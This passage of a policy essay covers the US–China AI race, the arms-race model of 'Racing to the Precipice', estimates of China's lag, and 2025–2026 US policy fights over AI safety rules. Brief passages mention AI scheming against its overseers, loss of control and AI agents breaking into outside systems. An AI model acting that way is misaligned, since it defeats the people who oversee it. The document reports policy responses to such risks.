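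They also give an example of why a government might build a system that could kill everyone. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If the chance of losing control is 30%, it will not. This example illustrates the fifth premise, which no measurement of the American lead can settle. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule was the greater danger. Some people would refuse the gamble at any odds. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending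 mankind.

### How a close race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates all of these essays, gives a mathematical version of the idea that a large lead allows caution. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of care from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's care, and otherwise causes a disaster.

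A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's capability. Let g be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, k the leader's level of care, and e the enmity between them, from 0 to 1. To overtake, the runner-up has to take less care than k − g, so it can expect slightly less than k − g from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect k(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability k. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as k(1 − e) is at least k − g, so the leader can raise k to g/e, up to the maximum of 1. With an advantage of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's level of care is only 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls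 to 0.4, care rises to 0.5.

In the model, more enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and two thirds if every team knows them all. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) attributes this result to the assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. If luck also affects who wins, learning that the gap is wide can make both sides more cautious, and public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer.

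The model partly supports Amodei's argument, since a leader with a bigger advantage can take more care. But the leader's care depends on the ratio of its lead to the enmity between the teams. Export controls may widen the lead while persuading each government that the other's victory would be intolerable, and if the lead and the enmity both double, the leader is no more careful than before. In the model, teams also choose only once and cannot pause or negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues' work is useful for showing which way certain pressures push, but their probabilities should not be read as forecasts for the United States and China.

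### The American lead in 2026

Recent estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones run from a couple of weeks to nine months. The most thorough public measurement was published in May by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated the difficulty of each test question and the ability of each model together, which placed all the models on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

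DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition math problems. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can pick benchmarks on which their models do well, or train on public questions. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but its estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because it chose its tests in advance and kept some of them secret.

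Then, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models in a ranking for front-end coding, which deals with what users see. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 found K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, based on Moonshot's published results. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

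Government testers found a much larger difference in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of them. The testers called the results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months. Even so, American models clearly still led in hacking, one of the abilities that security hawks fear most.

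Chinese models have nevertheless drawn closer overall. NDTV reported a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a performance gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% by October. These percentages are a poor guide to how many months behind China is, because two models' scores on a test converge as both approach full marks, even if one model is far better at harder work.

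The trend may not last. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Leaving aside the claim of a couple of weeks, most of these estimates fall between four and nine months. If copying plays no part in Chinese progress, a six-month American pause would leave anything from a two-month Chinese lead to a three-month American lead. If half of Chinese progress depends on copying, America would keep a lead of one to six months. The hawks' basic claim is therefore sound. At the present gap, a six-month pause by the United States alone would use up most or all of its lead unless Chinese developers depend heavily on copying.

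Most of the estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. The formula depends instead on how long China will take to reach today's American level, which could be longer if its developers lack compute. The estimates also compare only released models, so they leave out any that either side has kept private.

### What China can do and what it wants

China could more easily catch up with US developers that had paused than go on to build superintelligence with no leader to follow. Chips are the main obstacle. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of making enough chips within a few years, but the evidence so far is against him. Executives at leading Chinese developers have called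 the shortage of compute a main constraint.

Anthropic says that Chinese companies stay close to American ones by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. It competes with those companies and wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress their dependence. A former ByteDance researcher has also described distillation as a shortcut, but nobody has published a good estimate of s. A pause in American *training* would not stop chip smuggling or rentals, and Chinese engineers could still use existing American models to speed up their own research. The evidence supports the second premise for matching today's best models, but it is much weaker on whether China could build superintelligence on its own.

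It is harder to establish what China's leaders want. They plainly want a leading position in AI. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists hope "intelligentization" will help their forces catch up with and then surpass America's. But the government's AI+ Initiative concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and the state, which a country can pursue vigorously without trying to build superintelligence. Tegmark would add that a ruling party obsessed with control has good reason not to build it.

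The evidence from Chinese companies is also mixed, but at least some are aiming for the frontier, whatever Beijing's plans emphasise. The German broadcaster DW reported in July that Chinese firms had responded to the chip controls by concentrating on open models built on "good enough" technology. Kimi K3 doesn't fit that description well. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model anyone had announced, and Moonshot designed it for long coding tasks and complex reasoning. Anthropic also says Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private, as American companies do.

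The public record on whether China would stop covers only its behavior while America is racing. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 both countries were voicing concern about the risks but still building stronger models. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American delegations sent to discuss AI safety had met with little Chinese interest. This is reason to doubt that Beijing would follow an American pause out of goodwill. It is much weaker evidence about how Beijing would respond to an offer to stop together, because in return for stopping, China would get an end to American progress that it might otherwise be unable to match.

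## The Trump administration's 2025 case that safety rules help China

In 2023, Mike Rounds and the Senate's witnesses cited China as a reason not to stop training. During 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress gave the same reason for rejecting much milder measures, such as safety reports, audits, technical standards and state laws. Most of these would not have halted any training runs, so the newer argument depended on the further claim that complying with such rules would take enough time or money to endanger the American lead.

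### The January order and DeepSeek

Trump repealed President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as soon as he took office and issued a second order on 23 January, as CFR's *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* explains. Biden's order had, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the second order, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of "global AI dominance". He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order calls earlier policies "barriers to American AI innovation" but doesn't identify a project that they had delayed, and it never mentions China.

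Within days, the argument turned to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to build. David Sacks, whom Trump had recently appointed as his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that R1 proved Trump right to rescind Biden's order. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Rounds had asked the same question about a six-month halt, whereas Biden's order mainly required frontier developers to report to the government.

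His other statements that week make the complaint less convincing. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks said R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1, which had come out roughly four months earlier, and he put the American lead at three to six months. OpenAI had released o1 while Biden's order was in force. Sacks also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation to learn from OpenAI's models, as Fortune (2025) reported. A separate Fortune article (2025) reported that DeepSeek had named access to chips as its biggest bottleneck. Repealing an American reporting rule does not change distillation or access to chips, both of which affect how quickly China catches up.

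### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February, Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". The specific laws he attacked were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its GDPR, which covers privacy, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also urged politicians to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, because the rule might serve the company rather than the public.

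Without naming China, Vance said that "authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that they sold cheap, subsidised equipment abroad. He proposed protecting American AI and chips from theft, which safety advocates also want. At the end of his speech, he came closest to arguing that safety rules help China. He compared AI to a sword that is dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones, and warned against choosing to "hold ourselves back". But he added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window".

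Supporters drew the connection more plainly. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, presented the speech as proof that Washington did not want to join efforts to slow or pause AI. It argued that autocratic governments would step in if regulation weakened Western technology companies, and cited DeepSeek as a warning.

PBS reported that more than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's pledge to promote responsible AI, while the United States and Britain did not. A pledge is easy to sign, so China's signature is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its own developers. But the list of signatories doesn't fit the view that America is always ready to be careful and China always refuses.

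### The Cruz hearing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023. When the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI on 8 May 2025, Axios (2025) reported that the mood in Congress had swung dramatically towards little or no regulation. The committee's chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by saying that America "has to beat China" and faced a choice between the light regulation of the early internet and the "command and control policies of Europe" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025, transcript).

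Besides licensing, Cruz objected to audits, risk assessments, a testing regime for discrimination, and even government "guidance documents" on best practice, which he compared to something out of Orwell. He said that even "the supposedly benign kind" of regulation could choke innovation. Afterwards he said that losing the AI race to China would be "catastrophic", as Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reported.

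Cruz's main evidence came from Europe. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. European firms also receive only 6% of the world's funding for AI startups. These figures may be a fair reason to worry about heavy regulation in general, but most of the gap opened before anyone had written rules for frontier models. Cruz also credited virtually all of America's extra growth to technology and shale energy together, and AI testing rules can't explain the part that came from shale.

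Cruz also counted a chip rule among the regulations that help China. Biden's "diffusion rule" limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, partly to stop chips from reaching China indirectly. Cruz argued that it would hand foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. Politicians were by then using the China objection against a measure meant to hold China back. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also disliked the numerical caps but wanted to keep the rule's security standards for data centres.

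Cruz then asked the four executives testifying how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process would be. Altman called it "disastrous", and Smith said that preapproval requirements "would really slow innovation". They were answering a question about licensing, so their answers don't show that a test or a published safety plan would do similar damage. As an example of what he feared, Cruz cited California's SB 1047, which he described as a "California DMV for AI model registration" that had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, the state's legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and outside audits, but not to get approval before training.

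Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, replied that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. When he asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman said it wasn't. Altman thought some policy was good, but he had grown more afraid of it going too far. On the milder measures, the industry's position was closer to Schatz's than Cruz's speech suggested.

### What the Action Plan kept

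In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. In his opening words, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as global competitors raced to exploit new technologies. The introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints with comments, compares the contest to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The White House plan's first recommendation is "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation".

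The same list includes investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its answers, and robustness is a model's ability to work properly in unfamiliar conditions. Other items call for an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem" and for protecting commercial and government AI. *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, also lists national security assessments and biosecurity. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, welcomed much of this and singled out three proposed actions on interpretability and the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models.

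The administration wanted federal agencies to learn how to test and understand advanced models, partly because the armed forces would need models they could rely on. It evidently did not regard safety work as a waste of time that would let China win. AGORA classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than to the private sector. Safety advocates disagreed with the administration largely on this point, because they wanted to require developers to act on what the tests found.

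Some supporters of American AI leadership thought the plan did too little. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) praised the plan's efforts to speed up growth but listed gaps that might need "more proactive federal involvement". The first gap was that even the designers of advanced models do not fully understand how the models work.

The plan also proposed to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI rules. That is a reason for America to develop good standards of its own, and it is hard to reconcile with Cruz's claim two months earlier that "standards" is often a code word for regulation. Cruz nevertheless used a later hearing on the plan to promote his SANDBOX Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity* presents as a way around outdated federal regulations.

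### The December order against state laws

On 11 December, after Congress had failed to bar state AI laws, Trump signed an order against them. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy", again without naming China. It says American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

The order lists three objections to state laws: they create 50 different sets of rules, some force "ideological bias" into models, and some reach beyond the state's borders. Only the first has much to do with speed. The order's example of bias is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which affects how companies use AI in everyday decisions but has little bearing on whether anyone can control a frontier model.

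Trump's order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most onerous ones within 90 days, but it did not itself void any of them. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked two of his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft had to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own purchases of AI, but the order set no such limit on the task force or the list. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. A single federal duty to report was therefore still possible, even though Sacks had begun the year by attacking an earlier order that contained one.

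Trump spoke about China more directly at the signing, where he said "There's only going to be one winner", according to The Colorado Sun (2025). He argued that Chinese companies have a single place to go for government approval. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025) quotes him as saying China is unified "because they have one vote and that's President Xi". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that he said American companies also needed one source of approval, and that he added "you can have disapproval too".

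This argument supports having a single regulator, which could be a federal licensing office. Yet in May, Altman had told Cruz that requiring prior government approval would be disastrous for America's chances. If Chinese developers have to seek approval from Beijing and are still close behind, an approval requirement can't be disastrous by itself. A defender of the order could answer that Chinese officials grant approvals quickly or ask mostly about politics. But then the effect of an approval requirement would depend mainly on how the regulator applies it.

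### Sacks's reasons

Sacks, who championed the December order, objected mainly to the number of state rules. At the signing he counted over 1,000 bills in state legislatures, more than 100 of them already passed, and complained of "50 states running in 50 different directions" (Hendrix (2025), *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). He also suspected established companies of using safety rules to shut out competitors. In October he accused Anthropic on X of trying to capture its regulators by spreading fear, and blamed it for much of the states' regulatory activity. In August he had written that predictions of a "rapid take-off", in which one model improves itself and leaves all the others behind, were proving wrong because the leading models performed similarly. He made similar arguments in 2026, warning in January that "1,200 different AI laws" could make America lose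 the race (Fortune (2026)) and in June that limits on access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

The number of bills exaggerates the burden. By Sacks's own figures, only about a tenth had passed, and Hendrix calls the claim of 1,000 bills disputed. Companies also have to follow only the laws that apply to them, and many AI laws cover particular uses rather than building frontier models.

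Vance's point about regulatory capture is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers that a startup can't. But large companies also lobby against rules. According to Bloomberg Government, the December order followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vance's question about who benefits from a regulation also applies to removing one. In either case, knowing who benefits doesn't settle whether the policy is good for the country.

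Sacks's doubt about rapid takeoff is a deeper problem for the case, because if the leading models stay close in ability, nobody is about to win permanently, and a developer that loses a few weeks can make them up. Trump's "one winner" requires somebody to take a lasting lead. Sacks could avoid the contradiction by saying that the race is for customers, as Smith did at the May hearing. Smith said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted first, and pointed to Huawei's success in selling 5G equipment. In that case, America could lose a market by releasing models slowly, even without any takeoff. But Smith also said in his written statement that countries would use American AI only if they could trust it, so some safety rules might win customers.

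### How much time would the rules take?

Cruz put no figure on the delay in his opening statement, and neither did the executives who answered his question about prior approval. They could only measure delays in construction. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, called the difficulty of building large projects America's "Achilles heel". Smith said that Microsoft usually got its state and local permits for data centres in six to nine months, but that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24. If months matter, speeding up these permits is a more obvious way to save them than cutting safety tests.

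How much a test delays a developer depends on what has to wait for it. Suppose each test takes two weeks. If it holds up only a model's release while the engineers carry on with the next one, every model reaches the public two weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer can't start training the next model until the test is over, the delays add up, and after six models it is 12 weeks behind. That would use up nearly all of a three-month lead, the low end of Sacks's estimate. A company that puts 2% of its effort into compliance paperwork loses about a week a year, assuming its progress is proportional to its effort.

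Judging by these illustrative numbers, the administration's argument is strongest against licensing and a true patchwork of state rules. If fifty states each required their own two-week test, one after another, a model would be delayed by almost two years. States could avoid this by accepting one another's results, or Congress could set one national test. The argument is much weaker against published safety plans, incident reports and a single round of testing before release.

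Critics at the May hearing went further and argued that some rules would save time. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, compared AI standards to the shared protocols that let the internet grow quickly. She asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set them. Three of the four executives said yes, and Altman said it could be helpful but wasn't necessary. Intrator said standards give everyone a common vocabulary, which "allows for acceleration". The comparison fits some rules better than others. A shared protocol makes products work together, but a test for dangerous biological knowledge may simply delay a release. Such a test could still be worth the delay, but its supporters would have to defend it on safety grounds.

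### Chip sales and the American lead

If a few weeks of American delay would endanger the lead, extra computing power for Chinese developers should endanger it too. In Paris, Vance had promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". But on 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Three days later, he signed the order against state laws. Cantwell had already complained in May that a president should not bring export controls into trade negotiations, and officials from Trump's first term had criticised his earlier decision to drop a chip ban.

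Sacks answered that strict limits weaken American technology's position and let China offer its own alternatives, according to Wccftech. This is a fair point about buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia, who might otherwise turn to Huawei. It is less persuasive about Chinese AI companies, because DeepSeek had said that it lacked chips more than anything else. When the lead is three to six months, a large supply of H200s could easily matter more than a two-week test.

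## Populist Republicans who back AI risk laws

The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, five months before Trump signed his order against such laws. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the Republican who led that vote, talks about beating China as readily as Ted Cruz does. She and Josh Hawley are the most prominent of a small group of Republicans in Congress who are hard on China and also want binding rules for AI developers. Their bills would make companies undergo tests and pay for harm they cause. They have said much less about whether anyone should stop building more powerful AI.

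### The Senate vote of July 2025

Cruz championed the ban, which was part of Trump's "big, beautiful bill" budget package and would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. People in Washington called it a "moratorium", although it would have halted regulation rather than AI. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republicans opposed it because they valued their own states' AI laws and because it put popular internet grants at risk.

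Blackburn first tried to soften the ban by agreeing with Cruz to cut it from ten years to five, but she then dropped the deal. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that on the evening of 30 June she submitted an amendment with Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and fellow Republican Susan Collins of Maine to remove the whole provision. She said the ban could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, she thought Congress should pass its own protections before blocking those of the states.

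The Senate voted shortly after four the next morning, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted to keep the ban. The count exaggerates the support for strict rules, because even Cruz backed the amendment once the compromise had collapsed, conceding that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". A few uneasy Republicans probably mattered more than the final tally. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservatives were uncomfortable voting for the budget with the AI provision in it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* recounts that the budget then passed by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. With a margin that thin, party leaders could hardly risk losing another vote.

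Fear of losing control of AI played little part in this vote. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's examples of what states could do for consumers concerned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The vote suggests that Republicans would not give up their states' protections for the AI race while Congress had no replacement, but it is poor evidence of what senators thought about superintelligence.

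### Hawley's two bills of 2025

Hawley introduced his main China bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, on 29 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington. It would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, and forbid American companies to invest in Chinese AI or do AI research with Chinese partners. Taken literally, the import ban might apply to an American who downloads a DeepSeek model. The research ban could also cover joint work on safety, which the two countries would probably need if they ever wanted to check each other's compliance with a pause.

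On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. FedScoop noted that Trump was moving away from Biden's emphasis on AI safety at the time.

The January bill would restrict American developers only in their dealings with China, while the September bill would regulate them regardless of what China did. Cruz sees the rivalry with China as a reason to leave American companies alone. Hawley wants both to restrict dealings with China and to regulate American developers, and neither bill makes one conditional on the other.

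### How the Risk Evaluation Act would work

The Act covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for commercial use. Biden's repealed order used the same threshold. A developer comes under the Act by taking steps to start a training run, so the developer's duties can begin before the model exists. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. This requirement protects companies from an ambitious official, but it could also leave the threshold out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

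A covered developer would have to take part in a testing programme and give the Energy Department what it needed for the tests. On request, that could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training.

The department, which already oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would try to get around a model's safeguards using methods at least as good as those of real attackers. Much of the work would be classified, and independent assessors would take part where feasible. The testers would estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it.

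A China hawk could have written most of that list, but it also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which brings the populist concern with jobs and corporate power into a bill about catastrophic risk. It's hard to see how the department would test for such erosion. Testers can put a model in a simulated office and see whether it lies, but its effect on wages depends on thousands of employers. The definition of loss of control is also loose. It includes any system that operates beyond its designers' intended scope, which could describe an ordinary software fault.

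A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, either by selling access or by publishing the weights. It would also be fined at least $1 million for each day it refused, with no stated maximum, even if it kept the model private.

The Act would require testing but sets no standard that a model must meet. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and could recommend ways to contain them, but it could not block a developer that cooperates from releasing its model, even if the tests go badly. This is stricter than requiring companies to publish their plans, but less strict than licensing or prohibition.

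The department would have to give Congress a plan for a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days of the Act becoming law, and update the plan every year. The plan would have to cover standards, certification and licensing, and propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing. Congress would decide whether to act on it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

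It would also have to prepare options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The Act defines superintelligence less strictly than most researchers do. A system would qualify if it could match people at most tasks, work on its own for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that might escape human control. Officials might therefore have to consider how to prevent superintelligence well before a machine greatly exceeded the best humans.

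### What became of the bills

The Senate referred the Act to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026. In September, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, which Solender obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They got no promise of a vote. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no AI solution that was going to get a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If Congress has not passed the Act by early January 2027, when the new Congress meets and Republicans lose their Senate majority, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

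Senator Marsha Blackburn put a similar testing programme into a much larger bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the bill as "one rulebook" that would protect Americans and help the country win the AI race. The bill would also let people sue developers over defective AI systems and require developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. According to the National Law Review, developers of models that could cause a catastrophe would also have to draw up protocols for that risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

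Blackburn, who saved the state laws, objected in 2025 to overriding them before Congress had passed protections of its own. Her draft of a single federal rulebook tries to supply some, so it need not be a change of mind. It was still a draft in late April. Tennessee elected her governor in November, according to West's *Gov.-Elect Blackburn Outlines First Legislative Priorities for 2027*, so another senator will have to carry it forward.

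Hawley has had more success with children's safety. His GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or encourage them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee passed it 22–0 on 30 April, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). By June the bill had stalled, and Hawley was complaining of pressure to keep it from a vote in the full Senate.

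In February, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had also introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centres supply their own power. Hawley's office argues in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026) that data centres' demand for electricity will double within four years. On 29 September, Hawley announced a bill on "rogue" AI agents. It would make companies liable for recklessly designing an agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one, and would make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to both.

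### What they have said about a halt

Hawley's main statements on AI in 2026 neither call for a pause in training nor reject one. In June, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026) argued for binding rules without mentioning a pause, superintelligence or China. He wrote that he wasn't asking people to be for or against AI. On safety, he discussed chatbots and teenagers, and called a child's bedroom the technology's "most dangerous frontier". He widened his focus after the Hugging Face incident in July, opening an investigation into OpenAI and holding a hearing on 30 September about attacks by AI agents, but the remedy he proposed there was liability.

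Hawley has changed his position on data centres. In March, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a bill to stop all new data centre construction. Hawley said only that the bill "gets at" local worries about electricity and water, as Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) reported. On 11 November, a week after Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, he called for a federal moratorium himself. According to Merino's *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (2026), he was the first Republican senator to do so. On X, he listed the moratorium among priorities for the next six weeks, along with suspending the gas tax and defunding Planned Parenthood.

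The moratorium would halt data centre construction to protect people's electricity bills. VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* reproduces a statement from Hawley's spokesperson saying that it should last until Congress guarantees that rates will not rise. Developers could keep training models in existing data centres, and construction could resume once the guarantees were law, however dangerous the models had become. Still, a long moratorium would slow the growth of compute, America's main advantage over China. Hawley did not make the halt conditional on what China does, so he has accepted a form of unilateral restraint that most hawks would refuse, though he has not described it that way.

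Some other Republicans back local or state halts to data centre construction. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas froze approvals of new data centres until the state had audited them. Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, said in Semafor's *Britt* that "we do not need a national moratorium" and that America had to win the race.

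Blackburn's announcement of her draft does not mention a pause, and its promise of victory in "the global race for AI dominance" is hard to reconcile with one. In June Jim Banks, who is better known as a security hawk, urged the administration to factor the risk of recursive self-improvement into its voluntary testing of the most advanced models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) describes his letter as a request for oversight that keeps pace with the technology, which is different from a request to pause development.

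Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has focused on the right of states to make their own AI rules. In December 2025 he proposed a state "bill of rights" for AI, with parental controls on chatbots and a ban on Chinese AI tools in government offices. He also wanted local governments to be able to refuse large data centres. The package did not limit the training of frontier models, but this does not show that he opposes a pause.

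Republicans outside this group were clearer in their refusals. Tim Sheehy of Montana thought it reasonable to expect "some guardrails" but said in Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026) that if America slowed down, "China will win". At Hawley's hearing, Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China".

On the populist right, support for prohibition has come mainly from people who do not hold office, such as Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. A bill to ban superintelligence appeared in September 2026, but it came from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as the work of leading progressives.

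### Why tests and liability

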